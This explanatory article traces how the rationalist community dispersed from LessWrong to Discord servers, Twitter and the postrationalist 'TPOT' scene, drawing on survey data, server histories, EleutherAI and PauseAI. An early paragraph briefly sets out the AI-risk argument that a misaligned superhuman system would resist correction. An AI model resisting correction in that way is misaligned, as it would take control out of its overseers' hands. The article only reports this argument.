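# Rationalists on Discord and Twitter: how a forum community dispersed and how its arguments about AI risk spread

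## Where did rationalists talk online once LessWrong went quiet?

The rationalist community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence; LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009; and the blogs of Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is distinct from philosophical rationalism, which treats reason as the main source of knowledge. Members study how human judgement goes wrong, borrow tools from probability theory and psychology to correct it, and try to use those tools in their own lives. Many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

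Concern about AI came before the forum. Around 2001 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list and a chat channel, where, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the reasoning of the people he argued with often frustrated him. He tried working on AI safety alone, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the thinking skills he believed the research required. He hoped to return to technical work once the community could train its own researchers. His concern was AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The basic argument is that if a system were far more capable than people and its makers had failed to get its goals right, it would have a reason to resist correction and would be able to do so.

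In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His long series of daily essays there, the Sequences, became the founding texts of LessWrong. Anyone could register on LessWrong, post and comment, and readers voted each contribution up or down. Yudkowsky also wrote a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. It brought in 542 (26%) of the readers who answered a 2016 survey, more than any other route.

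According to LessWrong, the site peaked in 2011–13 and reached its low point in 2016–17, mostly because people found other things to do. An in-person community had grown in the Bay Area. Yudkowsky went back to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation he had helped to found, and others were busy with the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning techniques mostly offline. Prominent writers started their own blogs, where they didn't have to worry about whether a subject suited the forum. In 2015 and 2016, members also complained about the site itself. Some found the voting and nitpicking intimidating, and moderators lacked the technical tools to stop one persistent troll from using a string of fake accounts to vote down other people's comments. These are participants' explanations, and nobody has measured how much each one contributed.

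Members called the scattered blogs, chats and social networks the "diaspora".

### What the 2016 survey measured

In the spring of 2016, a member who posted as ingres took over the community's periodic survey from Alexander and renamed it the LessWrong Diaspora Survey. It was meant to find out where everyone had gone, and it drew 3,083 responses.

Of the 2,030 people who answered a survey question about commenting, 1,718 (84.6%) had not commented on LessWrong that year. The survey's organiser thought this reflected very badly on the site, though it is a little less damning given that 54% of respondents had never registered an account and so had never commented. Of the 642 respondents who had ever posted, 332 had done so within the past year, so about half of the site's writers had stopped posting. The true share was probably higher, since people who had left the site completely were unlikely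 to take the survey.

The survey also asked in which venues people were active members. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Venue | Active members | Published share | Share of the 1,950 who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex (Alexander's blog) | 832 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit | 244 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
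| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| LessWrong chat channel (IRC) | 76 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Rationalist Twitter | 59 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| LessWrong Slack | 55 | 1.8% | 2.8% |

The Twitter row shows why the two percentage columns differ. The organiser filtered out 13 responses and divided the 59 active members by the remaining 3,070, which gives 1.9%. But 1,120 of those people left the question blank, which doesn't mean they would have answered "no". Dividing by the 1,950 who answered gives about 3%. The same correction raises the percentage in every row by more than half and leaves the order unchanged.

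Twitter was a minor venue in 2016 on either reading. Tumblr had caught up with LessWrong, and the organiser expected it to be well ahead by the following year. Discord, a chat service that opened in 2015, was not among the published options, so the results don't show how many rationalists already used it. Some of the 192 people in private groups may have been there. The chat venues on the list were Slack and several channels on IRC, an older text-chat system. One of those channels, with ten active members, was for postrationalists, people shaped by the community who had come to think that explicit reasoning was useful but not enough.

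Membership also leaves out people who read without joining. Among the respondents, Slate Star Codex had 1,137 regular readers. Yudkowsky's personal Facebook page had 325, more than the 239 who regularly read LessWrong, the forum he had founded.

These figures may not hold for rationalists who didn't take the survey, because respondents chose themselves and where they came from depended on who shared the link. In *HOWTO*, a 2017 post-mortem on the next survey, the organiser recalled that Alexander and other bloggers had promoted the 2016 survey to their readers. Promotion on Slate Star Codex would have drawn many of that blog's readers, so its lead over LessWrong is partly a product of the method, though the size of the effect is unknown.

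The 2017 survey drew about 300 completed responses, down from more than 1,600 the year before. According to *HOWTO*, the software was faulty, the form was too long, and Alexander did not link to it. The organiser had also dropped the word "diaspora" from the survey's title. People in a Slate Star Codex chatroom who had read the Sequences said they skipped the survey because they had no affiliation with LessWrong. The drop in responses therefore does not show that the community shrank.

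The rise in 2016 is also suspect, because the surveys may have counted responses differently. The organiser took the doubling of responses, from 1,503 in the previous survey to 3,083, as a sign that the community had migrated and not shrunk. But the 3,083 included partly completed forms, while Alexander had run the earlier surveys on Google Forms, which normally keeps only submitted forms. If the 1,503 were all finished forms, they should be compared with the 1,600 or so finished ones in 2016, and most of the growth disappears.

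Respondents used the word "LessWrong" to mean different things. When asked whether they would consider rejoining, 668 people said they had never left, nearly twice the number who called themselves active members of the site. Some of them probably meant that they had never left the community or its meetups. Careless answers seem to have been a smaller problem. The organiser had included their own unfinished website in the list of venues to catch people who ticked everything, and only four people claimed to be active there.

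The survey shows that at least several hundred people who identified with the community were active somewhere other than LessWrong, and it roughly ranks the venues used by the people its link reached. It cannot show the size of the community or the share of all rationalists who used Twitter. It also did not track individuals from one site to another, and some had only ever known the blogs, so it cannot show that a given person left LessWrong for Tumblr.

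There was no great demand in 2016 for more talk about AI. When the organiser asked what people would want from a successor to LessWrong, 821 respondents wanted no change in the amount of attention to AI, 454 wanted less and 184 wanted more. The question was about the focus of a website, and a person could be tired of reading about AI risk and still believe in it. Respondents did want more attention to outside sources (1,042 people) and more testing of ideas against data (1,107).

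### LessWrong's revival

The forum survived. In the same survey, 557 people said they would consider coming back and another 205 said they would on certain conditions, which were overwhelmingly about having something worth reading. Late in 2016, several long-standing members began a campaign to post there again. They argued that the community needed a single place for conversation, with a body of writing that everyone could be assumed to know, where arguments could build on earlier ones and somebody would notice if an author ignored a rebuttal.

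*A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes how a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017 and rebuilt it on new software. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, the announcement of the public trial, credited the progress to having dedicated staff. It also promised veteran users a vote on the switch and said that if they rejected the new design, the team would probably turn LessWrong into an archive. The trial began on 20 September 2017. On 28 October, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky began publishing a new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the new site in instalments. The team had asked him for it to attract people to the site.

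The revival mostly worked. By 2019 activity had recovered from the slump and held steady, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. The site's usage data from that year show that the number of people posting each month was roughly three quarters of its historical level and that more new users were reading and voting than ever before, but commenting remained far below its old volume. Posts had doubled in length, to a median of about 1,000 words. An analyst on the team guessed that Facebook and other social media now met some of the needs the old forum had met, and that the new forum served a different purpose. This is only a hypothesis, but it is consistent with essays returning to LessWrong while much of the casual talk did not.

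The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, and took on wider projects for the community. Alexander's blog, renamed Astral Codex Ten, also kept a large following. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 responses to his reader survey. Discord and Twitter therefore supplemented the forum and the blog rather than replacing them.

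### How Discord and Twitter differ as places to talk

The AI Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for technical research, has a copy of LessWrong's history page with an undated list of venues used by the rationalist diaspora. The list puts Discord under "Chat", with IRC and Slack, and groups Twitter with Tumblr and Facebook as places to find individual members.

A Discord server is a group chat that its owner divides into channels, usually by subject. People normally join through an invitation link, and only members can read the messages, except on the minority of servers that are open to anyone. The owner can also limit a channel to certain members. On Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, a post is public unless its author has locked the account. In 2023 the company limited what visitors could see without logging in, but anyone with an account can still read any public post.

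Discord and Twitter differ just as much in moderation. Each Discord server has its own rules on top of the company's, and its owner appoints volunteers who can delete messages, silence people or expel them. Moderators of a server with a few hundred people can therefore enforce norms that would be hopeless among strangers, such as a ban on politics in one channel or a requirement to define disputed terms. But members depend on the judgement of whoever holds those powers. Twitter has no local moderators. The company enforces one set of rules for everybody, and users can block or mute people and limit who replies to their own posts, but they cannot remove anyone from the wider conversation.

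Old discussions survive on both Discord and Twitter but are hard to use. Members of a Discord server can search past messages in the channels they have access to. General search engines do not normally index those messages, so outsiders will not find the discussions or learn that they took place. Public Twitter posts can be searched by words, author and date, but a long argument there is split into short posts and branching replies that a later reader may have to piece together. LessWrong keeps a post and all its comments on one page at a stable address, which makes an argument much easier to cite years later. The 2016 campaigners wanted arguments to accumulate, and by that standard both platforms are worse than the forum they supplemented.

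Twitter and Discord differ most in how strangers come across a message. A Twitter user who follows one rationalist sees whatever that person reposts, including posts by people the user has never heard of. Someone who disagrees with a post can quote it with a comment, which puts the original in front of a hostile audience. Twitter's recommendation system also shows users posts from accounts they do not follow, chosen partly by how much reaction the posts are getting. A remark meant for a few hundred acquaintances can therefore reach millions of people who know nothing about the argument it was part of. A Discord message stays with the people who have access to the channel unless a member copies it or posts a screenshot elsewhere.

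## How did Discord servers become a home for rationalist conversation?

Outsiders cannot read most Discord messages, so nearly everything they know about the rationalist servers comes from the people who founded or moderated them. These accounts are fairly consistent about how the servers began, but it is much harder to check how busy each server was or how much its conversations mattered.

### The first servers

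One of the earliest hubs was Exegesis, a private server that a rationalist on Tumblr set up for his friends, some of whom were not rationalists. Elo recalled that it soon became a regular hub in *Announcing the great bridge*, a 2017 post about linking the community's chat groups. Newcomers had to get in through Tumblr.

The Slate Star Codex server grew out of the blog's comment section. Alexander posted a link to it in an open thread, a regular post where readers could discuss anything. By 9 April 2017, Slate Star Codex's *OT73* (2017) was listing the server beside the blog's Reddit forum as another place to talk. Elo thought the server probably had more political conversation than the others. LessWrong Wiki's *Discord* lists a "Culture war" channel for this, along with "Media" and "Gaming" channels. A third server came from r/rational, a Reddit forum for rationality and for "rational fiction",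 in which characters solve their problems by careful thinking.

The founder of the LessWrong server, who posts as ex cinera, said the success of two earlier servers, Exegesis and the Slate Star Codex server, had prompted him to create it. In his 2017 announcement he wrote that LessWrong no longer really worked as a place for conversation and that the IRC, Facebook and Skype groups were doing no better. He had thought Discord was a fad until he spent time on it. He offered the server as an addition to what the community already had and did not claim that it would reunite the diaspora.

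### The dispute over the platform

The announcement started an argument about whether rationalists should use Discord. One critic objected that it was closed-source, had no option for encryption, and had caught on only because gamers had adopted it. The community already had an IRC channel and a Slack group, and another service would split it again. The critic wanted Matrix, an open standard for chat that could already connect to IRC and Slack.

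The founder conceded nearly all the technical points. He called Discord badly built, expected it to die once its investors realised that nobody would pay for it, and said he would then push for Matrix. But people were already on Discord. He said, without giving figures, that the Slate Star Codex and Tumblr servers had gained more users in several days than IRC, Skype or LessWrong had in several weeks. He also argued that a community had to exist before anyone could move it to better software.

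The founder was right about where people would go but wrong about Discord, which survived. In 2025 the company hired a former Activision executive to run it and confirmed that it was moving towards going public. Open alternatives struggled to attract people. *New discussion platform for Less Wrong community (Mastodon instance)* (rayalez, 2017), posted on 17 April 2017, announced a site for the community built on open-source social networking software. The post got no comments. This is weak evidence by itself, because an announcement can fail for many reasons. But someone who later set up a gaming server for rationalists gave much the same reason for choosing Discord, saying that the services that didn't collect data were unpopular and would have stunted the group's growth.

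According to Muni Town's *A bridge beyond Discord*, the developers of Roomy, a rival chat app, once thought Matrix could replace Discord but found that it gave communities too little control over their own governance and too little ability to leave. Although the developers have their own product to promote, they built Roomy to connect to Discord channels so that communities could keep the members they already had there.

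The privacy objection applies however popular a server is, because the company can read the text on it. The warning about fragmentation was also sound. Around 2021, a LessWrong member who already knew of two groups for rationalists interested in investing received an invitation to a new one. He proposed listing all the groups and merging some. He thought people kept creating duplicates because they didn't know what already existed.

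The community might still have split into separate groups on Matrix. It had separate groups on IRC and Slack before it had any on Discord, and people also split off because they wanted different company or rules. Consolidation was also possible on Discord. Effective altruists' servers multiplied in a similar way, but by 2019 they had mostly settled on one, EA Corner, according to one of its moderators.

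### The plan to bridge five groups

Elo, who ran the LessWrong Slack, and organisers from four Discord servers (Exegesis, Slate Star Codex, r/rational and LessWrong) took a different approach to fragmentation. They planned to connect the groups without moving any of them.

Under the plan, a message in the main channel of the Slate Star Codex server would also appear in a side channel in each of the other four groups, and the bridge would carry replies back. Each group's main channel would be relayed to the other groups in the same way, making twenty side channels in all, four per group. Anyone who wasn't interested could mute them.

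The organisers kept the main channels separate because an attempt to bridge the LessWrong Slack and the LessWrong IRC channel about a year earlier had gone badly. Elo concluded that groups talked in different ways and at different paces, some chatting a little all day and others in bursts, and that joining their main channels directly would make each side feel the other was ruining its space. Elo also pointed out that a single room for everyone would run into the problem that people had settled in separate rooms for a reason and would not abandon their favourites.

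Elo warned in the post that if everyone tried the relay channels at once, the flood of messages might force the organisers to cut the connection within a week. Moderators might also have to mute or ban members who trolled another server. The organisers also worried about groups that wanted to read everyone else's main channel while hiding their own. Elo compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both lose if both defect, and expected that one group's refusal to share would lead others to refuse. For a private server like Exegesis, sharing also meant letting members of four other groups read its main conversation.

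The bridge was not running when Elo announced it. Elo explained in the comments that a relay program called matterbridge had persistent bugs. The organisers then planned a custom system using XMPP, an older chat standard, before switching to Matrix, the protocol the critic of Discord had recommended. No launch announcement is known, and members who discussed the scattered chat groups in 2019 and around 2021 did not mention a bridge, so if it ever ran, it probably did not last.

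### Which servers were busy?

The best available count comes from ex cinera, who by 2019 had spent two years running rationalist servers. He reported that, by various estimates, people had created between ten and a hundred of them in that time. As of 31 March 2019, only Slate Star Codex, r/rational and one of his own servers averaged more than 2,000 lines a day over a month, or about one every 43 seconds. No other server averaged more than 1,000 lines a day.

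He disclosed that he owned one of the three busiest servers, which gave him an interest in the result. He also owned the LessWrong server, which he listed among the small ones, so self-promotion cannot explain the whole ranking. He said he was writing a longer post with detailed statistics and graphs, but his LessWrong profile does not show one, and his word is the only support for the figures.

Line counts also measure how much people typed, which may have little to do with how many people took part or whether they said anything worthwhile. A few talkative friends can produce hundreds of one-line messages in an evening. *I have a love/hate relationship with Discord*, a set of personal notes on running chat communities, complains that the format rewards people with a lot of spare time.

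The small servers included EA Corner, LessWrong and MIRIxDiscord, an online group for people interested in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work. Ex cinera considered these in many ways more centrally rationalist than the busy ones. The busy servers may have had more traffic because they drew on the large existing readerships of a popular blog and a fiction forum, who could chat about anything once they arrived. The count cannot test this explanation, but it shows that people on a busy rationalist server were not necessarily talking much about rationality, let alone AI risk.

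Membership figures overstate participation because they include people who joined once and never came back. The Russian-language LessWrong group on Slack reported more than 2,000 registered users. About 150 of them visited in a given week, and about 50 posted.

Servers faded quickly, and directories soon went out of date. By 2019, many of the Discord groups on a community map had died, gone dormant or merged into others. Around 2021, one commenter said the LessWrong server had been "all but dead" when he last looked, which he attributed to the need for active, competent moderators.

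The LessWrong server nevertheless appears on a more recent list, which a member compiled after a minute's search found no existing one. The list has three entries: the LessWrong server for general discussion, a server for readers of Astral Codex Ten, and a European WhatsApp group that mostly arranges meetups. It leaves out neighbouring communities such as rational fiction and prediction markets, as well as the server of the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. Around 2021, a regular on that server said that talk about the show took up a single channel and that rationalists used the rest as a general hangout.

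Alexander does not run the Astral Codex Ten Discord server, which the blog's *Open Thread 263* calls unofficial, along with a Reddit forum and a bulletin board.

### What Discord did for AI risk

People worried about AI used Discord to find collaborators and get questions answered. EA Corner's moderators welcomed beginners, and its conversations ranged from introductory material to open research questions. Robert Miles, a British maker of AI safety videos, has a server whose members answered his viewers' questions and helped write a public question-and-answer site.

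There were eventually enough of these groups that volunteers kept a directory of AI safety communities, now part of aisafety.com. It reached 49 online groups and 12 student groups. Some of the coordination happened privately on Slack. The directory's maintainer was also preparing a group for funders that would be open only to people who could show they had directed at least $10,000 to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

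#### EleutherAI

EleutherAI is the clearest case of a Discord server producing research, although it did not begin as a rationalist project. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not released for others to run. According to EleutherAI's *Year One*, the idea began on Shawn Presser's Discord server as a half-joking exchange about a new paper. Leahy had access to specialised AI chips through a Google research programme. The group filled the channels of Presser's server with messages about the project, then moved to its own server, at first called LibreAI.

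The paper *EleutherAI* (2022) describes the early members as mainly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than academic machine learning. EleutherAI released the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020, followed by a series of language models. One of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was released in early 2022 and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

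Other groups also grew out of the server. EleutherAI's *Year Two Preface* reports that three groups of researchers had left to start their own organisations. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, a company that works on alignment. Another spin-off, OpenBioML, began as a separate Discord server for people replicating AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* describes how the group became an organisation with paid leadership and outside funding. EleutherAI explained that most contributors could not sustain cutting-edge research alongside a forty-hour job.

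EleutherAI's work may or may not have reduced AI risk. The group argues that open models let people outside a few companies study how such systems work and how to align them, but releasing a model also makes it available to people with other aims.

#### PauseAI

Campaigners used Discord differently. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. PauseAI says in an undated list of achievements that its server has more than 2,000 members and that the organisation has more than 100 volunteers. The Russian Slack figures are a reason not to treat the membership number as a count of active campaigners, and the number of volunteers may be closer.

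PauseAI has organised its volunteers into teams for tasks such as outreach and lobbying. According to PauseAI, each team has a "role" on its Discord server, a label attached to members' accounts. Most local groups also talk on the server, though some use WhatsApp.

By 2026 PauseAI had run a campaign across 12 national groups and a protest in London with 300 participants, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The organisation described it as the largest AI safety protest up to that point. It is unclear from this how much Discord contributed, since the national groups could also have organised through other tools.

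PauseAI tells its members that "if it's not written down, it doesn't exist", and it records decisions in Notion, a system for shared documents, rather than relying on Discord. Each record notes who made the decision and why.

Some volunteers have found Discord an obstacle. In *Alternative to Discord*, a thread from PauseAI's server, one of them proposed a parallel group on Telegram, a simpler messaging app, because Discord requires new members to download another program and get used to it. Outsiders can read the thread on Answer Overflow, a service that publishes Discord threads on the open web.

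## Who are the postrationalists, and what is "this part of Twitter"?

Sarah Perry, who wrote for the blog Ribbonfarm, described the postrationalists, or postrats, in *Ritual Epistemology* (2015) as people who tend to value true beliefs but have more sympathy than rationalists for religion, ritual and tradition. She said they also doubted whether science, in its current form, could solve humanity's problems or give people a sense of meaning. By 2016, some of them were gathering on rationalist Twitter, which was still small. "This part of Twitter", or TPOT, is a loose network of accounts that grew partly out of their conversations.

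### Two origin stories

Gordon Worley, a LessWrong writer who practises Zen, says postrationality began in Berkeley, California. In a talk he posted on LessWrong, *Postrationality: An Oral History*, he recalled a house party in 2014 or 2015 where he, Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii discussed Robert Kegan, a psychologist who thinks adults can pass through further stages of mental development. They started a book club that met every two or three weeks. Its members read Kegan; *The Inner Game of Tennis*, which Worley considers a Zen book disguised as a sports manual; *Impro*, a book on improvised theatre that deals with masks and trance; and *Meaningness*, an online book by David Chapman. They also interviewed one another to work out which of Kegan's stages each had reached.

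Worley thinks he introduced the word "postrationality" to this group. He had been reading about how postmodernism grew out of modernism and saw a parallel.

In the preface to a book of his tweets, Venkatesh Rao, who ran Ribbonfarm, gives an origin story that doesn't involve Berkeley. He credits Perry with starting "postrat twitter", one of many small subcultures that flourished on Twitter between about 2014 and 2018. Ribbonfarm was a landmark for several of them, and Rao had first met many of its contributors on Twitter. He says TPOT later made the blog part of its founding myth, somewhat awkwardly and mainly because of Perry.

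Worley's and Rao's descriptions of the postrationalists conflict less than they seem to. Worley describes a reading group and Rao describes a network of Twitter accounts, but the reading group eventually joined the Twitter conversation around Ribbonfarm. Berkeley cannot have been the only source of postrationalist ideas, because Worley's friends were already reading Chapman, Perry and Rao when they worked out their own.

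Neither circle seems to have invented the word. In September 2014 Scott Alexander published *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*, which drew the rationalist community as an imaginary country with postrationality as one region. Several readers asked what the word meant. One had looked through the blogs in that region and found nothing outside ordinary LessWrong opinion. This reader had seen the term applied only to Will Newsome, a member with a reputation for being incomprehensible.

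Later that year the blogger Darcey Riley wrote that she thought either Newsome or Steve Rayhawk had invented the term. She said she had redefined it and that it was probably her fault that it now referred to a cluster of blogs. When a reader quoted this under Worley's talk, Worley replied that he had forgotten about it and wasn't the best person to write an accurate history. The word was therefore in public use by the time Worley's group was forming. Riley's guess is the best evidence of who coined it, but without a dated post by Newsome or Rayhawk, it remains uncertain who used it first.

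### What postrationalists argue

Worley's group began with disappointment that many of their friends had taken courses at the Center for Applied Rationality but were not achieving their goals or improving their lives. Worley concluded that people needed not only to work out the right answer but also to absorb it into their habits and bodies, which he calls integration. He thinks rationalists saw that hard thinking solved some neglected problems and wrongly assumed it would solve the rest.

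Perry made a similar argument about institutions. In *Ritual Epistemology* she described the American courtroom as a ritual space, with robes, guarded doors and rules about who may say what. More than 97% of cases never reach trial, but the prospect of the ceremony shapes the settlements. She argued that courts exist to end disputes in a way people accept as final, and that a system which dropped the ceremony in favour of accuracy would probably do this badly. She thought people should worry about a ritual when it does more harm than good, and that they shouldn't abolish one just because it looks irrational.

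Rao objected in the comments that Perry had confused truth with meaning. Speaking in tongues may mean a great deal to a worshipper without proving anything, whereas the rules of evidence are a procedure for demonstrating facts to other people. Given this objection, Perry can still claim that ceremonies are often useful, but has much less support for treating them as a way of finding things out.

Chapman writes mainly about meaning, which he considers real but never fixed, neither an objective feature of the world nor something each person makes up. He also writes about "metarationality", the skill of moving between different systems of thought without treating any of them as complete. Worley regards metarationality and postrationality as basically the same thing. His earlier LessWrong post, *Outline of Metarationality*, bases the position on the problem of the criterion: a person needs a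 standard to recognise truths, but must already know some truths to trust that standard.

In *Rational Magic*, a spring 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Tara Isabella Burton reported that postrationalists thought measurable goals, such as distributing malaria nets or reducing AI risk, had crowded out the parts of a good life that are hard to measure. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. He had given up creative activities as useless and judged potential friends by how much they could help with work on existential risk. He changed his mind only after severe depression and an illness that left him unable to work. He also came to think that intuition was a powerful way to find the truth, and that rationalists neglected it because they associated it with mysticism.

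Alterman's experience is a reason to worry about how people organise their lives around AI risk, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### The rationalist reply

Many rationalists answer that whatever works is already rationality. Yudkowsky defined rationality as the way of thinking that wins, and he illustrated this with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A highly reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the person to take that box alone. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes seems certain to bring in an extra $1,000. But people who take only the second box almost always leave with $1 million, so Yudkowsky concluded that theirs is the rational choice. By the same standard, a rationalist should take up meditation or ritual if it improves their life, and the term "postrationalist"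 is unnecessary.

A critic quoted in *Metarationality* (2017) thought the prefix "post-" was just a way of claiming to be smarter. The critic pointed out that Yudkowsky used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, without ever calling this "post-mathematics".

Worley answered the objection in the questions after his talk, which appear in full in *A Short History of Postrationality*. He agreed that rationality could in principle include everything that works, but said that rationalists do not behave that way. He called the typical rationalist a secret logical positivist, meaning someone who assumes that a good enough model could describe the world completely, even if they deny believing it. Logical positivism was a twentieth-century movement that tried to base all knowledge on logic and observation.

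A LessWrong commenter replied that the flaws of logical positivism matter in philosophy but rarely in practice, and that they don't make the alternatives any better. Worley said the flaws would matter to anyone trying to prove that an AI system was aligned with human flourishing. Such a proof would have to spell out concepts that people normally leave vague because they share assumptions that an AI might not.

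Worley's answer makes the dispute about how rationalists actually behave, and the evidence for that is personal. When someone asked whether he had measured the benefits of postrationality, he said he had not, but he estimated that his average day had gone from a three or four out of ten to a nine over about 15 years. He attributed much of the improvement to Buddhist practice. His rating doesn't show how much of the change came from postrationality rather than from meditation or getting older. His impression of the friends who took the courses has the same weakness, since he had no comparison group.

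An anonymous essay, *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), agrees that rationality failed to deliver the success it promised but mostly blames competition. An athlete who discovers a better training method loses the advantage once rivals copy it. Telling the truth can also put people at a disadvantage when others reward fashionable beliefs. If this is right, the courses could have taught sound reasoning and still left students no more successful, even if neglecting the body or intuition made no difference.

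### How TPOT grew and who belongs to it

Twitter already had a circle of people on the edges of the community in 2014. In the comments on Alexander's map, one reader named 18 accounts, including his own, that were not strictly rationalist and did not fit the main political camps, but he did not call them postrationalists. According to Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot*, a group of Twitter users was called "postrat" by 2016.

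Rao says TPOT appeared towards the end of the 2014–18 period, while Know Your Meme says it appeared around the start of the pandemic. Both could be right if the name spread some time after the group formed. According to *Simclusters*, an essay on how groups form on Twitter, people who follow the same accounts develop shared jokes and minor celebrities, then notice that they are a group and name it. One such name, "Ingroup", began as a joke, but people who wanted to belong started using it in earnest.

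TPOT has no central site or membership list. People belong roughly to the extent that others in the network follow them and talk to them, so everyone sees a slightly different group. Burton uses "postrationalists" and "TPOT" as names for the same subculture, but Rao thinks TPOT descends only partly from postrat Twitter. Know Your Meme lists Rao among TPOT's prominent members, though he says he never saw himself as part of it and compares himself to a distant uncle.

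There is no agreed set of texts either. In *tpot lore & canon*, christineist (2024) compiled one list of important posts, warned that it did not represent the whole scene, and linked to more than a dozen lists by other people. One of these, *a postrationalist syllabus* by the pseudonymous eigenrobot, opens with the claim that postrationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist". Eigenrobot ranks Perry as the most important postrationalist writer and Chapman as the next most influential. The syllabus also includes the Unabomber's manifesto, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and Alexander, who as far as eigenrobot knows does not consider himself a postrationalist.

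That mixture of joking and sincerity is typical of the scene and makes it hard for outsiders to interpret. Many well-known accounts are also pseudonymous. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* argues that people who had watched political fights take over earlier discussions deliberately made themselves harder to understand, so that they would be harder to attack or exploit.

Members also wrote long threads, chains of linked tweets in which an author could develop an argument and readers could reply to or quote any single tweet. Rao credits the investor Marc Andreessen with inventing the practice and Visakan Veerasamy with taking it furthest, by linking his threads to one another in a dense web. In December 2019 Rao helped start Threadapalooza, an event in which people challenged each other to write threads of 100 tweets.

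Much of the conversation was never public. According to Burton, members also talked in private group chats, Discord servers and Zoom rooms, so someone who reads only the tweets misses much of how they know one another.

### From the pandemic to the present

The pandemic pushed more of people's lives online and strengthened the connections between postrationalists and older rationalists. In September 2020 Alterman wrote in a Twitter thread that a "metatribe" was emerging, a wider group that took both science and spirituality seriously without belonging to a political camp or a traditional religion. Several people Burton interviewed more than two years later knew the thread.

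Members also met in person, often at gatherings called Vibecamps. In June 2023, after someone complained on Twitter that some people at Vibecamp were awkward, a member who posts as Vivid Void replied that the only requirement for joining TPOT was to "resonate with us and what we're creating". Know Your Meme recorded 327 likes for the reply. The rule is welcoming but too vague to determine who is a member.

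Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Rao had decided to leave as soon as the purchase looked certain, and he now mostly reads X without posting. He says screenshots of text had already begun to replace threads before X ended them by offering long posts to paying users. But many of the most interesting people had been retreating to private spaces well before Musk arrived. Rao was writing about the trend in 2019, and he thinks the pandemic only delayed Twitter's decline. His account is good evidence of why one prominent user left, but not of how many others did. By early 2023, some of the scene had spread to Bluesky, a rival network then in its test phase, where a map of users showed a TPOT cluster.

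Press attention grew as some early figures withdrew. Burton's essay introduced the scene to readers of a magazine about science and society. In December 2024, internet users examined an X account that many believed belonged to Luigi Mangione, then the suspect in the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. The account had interacted with accounts in or near TPOT, which led Know Your Meme to publish *What Is 'TPOT' On Twitter?* (2024). Following or replying to an account is weak evidence of belonging to its circle, and it does not link the scene to the killing.

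Worley describes the community today as fragmented and too big to be a single group. He borrows an explanation from Chapman, who argues that a subculture's creators attract casual fans, and the fans attract people who want to exploit them. But in September 2025 the scene was still organised enough to found a body to look after its history.

### What the donated tweets can measure

That body runs the Community Archive, a public database to which users donate their own tweets. xiq (2024) said in *Upload to the Community Archive!* that the aim was to preserve the history of Twitter's subcultures and let people trace how ideas spread. Researchers had lost their usual route to such data on 12 July 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its data service, according to the Harvard Center for Geographic Analysis' *Harvard CGA Geotweet Archive v2.0* (2026).

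The archive held about 1 million tweets when Omar Shehata described it in *Twitter shut off API access*. *Uncovering a Privacy Vulnerability in the Community Archive* (alice, 2026) gives a later count of 5.5 million tweets and 11 million likes from 246 accounts. That count may date from early 2025, when alice began investigating the archive. It averages about 22,000 tweets per account, so the donors are unusually heavy posters. The number of accounts is neither an estimate of TPOT's membership nor a minimum, because donors volunteered and anyone can upload, whether or not they belong to TPOT. The data are better suited to studying how these donors talked.

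Even a complete archive of public posts would leave out the private chats, and including private material creates other problems. alice found that the archive had exposed tweets written for Twitter Circle, a feature that let authors choose who could see a post.

The project is small. Community Archive's funding page lists a total income of about €6,000.

### Criticisms and replies

Postrationalists' interest in religion and the occult draws criticism from believers as well as sceptics. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic writer who once worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, told Burton that postrationalists try religion as they might try a recreational drug, to see what it does for them. Burton likewise found that they largely ignored whether religious claims were true. Perry accepts the description but does not think it is a fault. She answers that no single set of rituals will last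 forever, and that people might instead identify the "micronutrients" that rituals supply and find new ways of providing them.

Worley has a different worry about mysticism. He thinks people need to learn rational thinking before they can move beyond it, and that outsiders cannot easily tell someone who has done so from someone who just dislikes thinking. People who disliked thinking could use the word "postrationality" to excuse it, and Worley says he soon regretted using the term.

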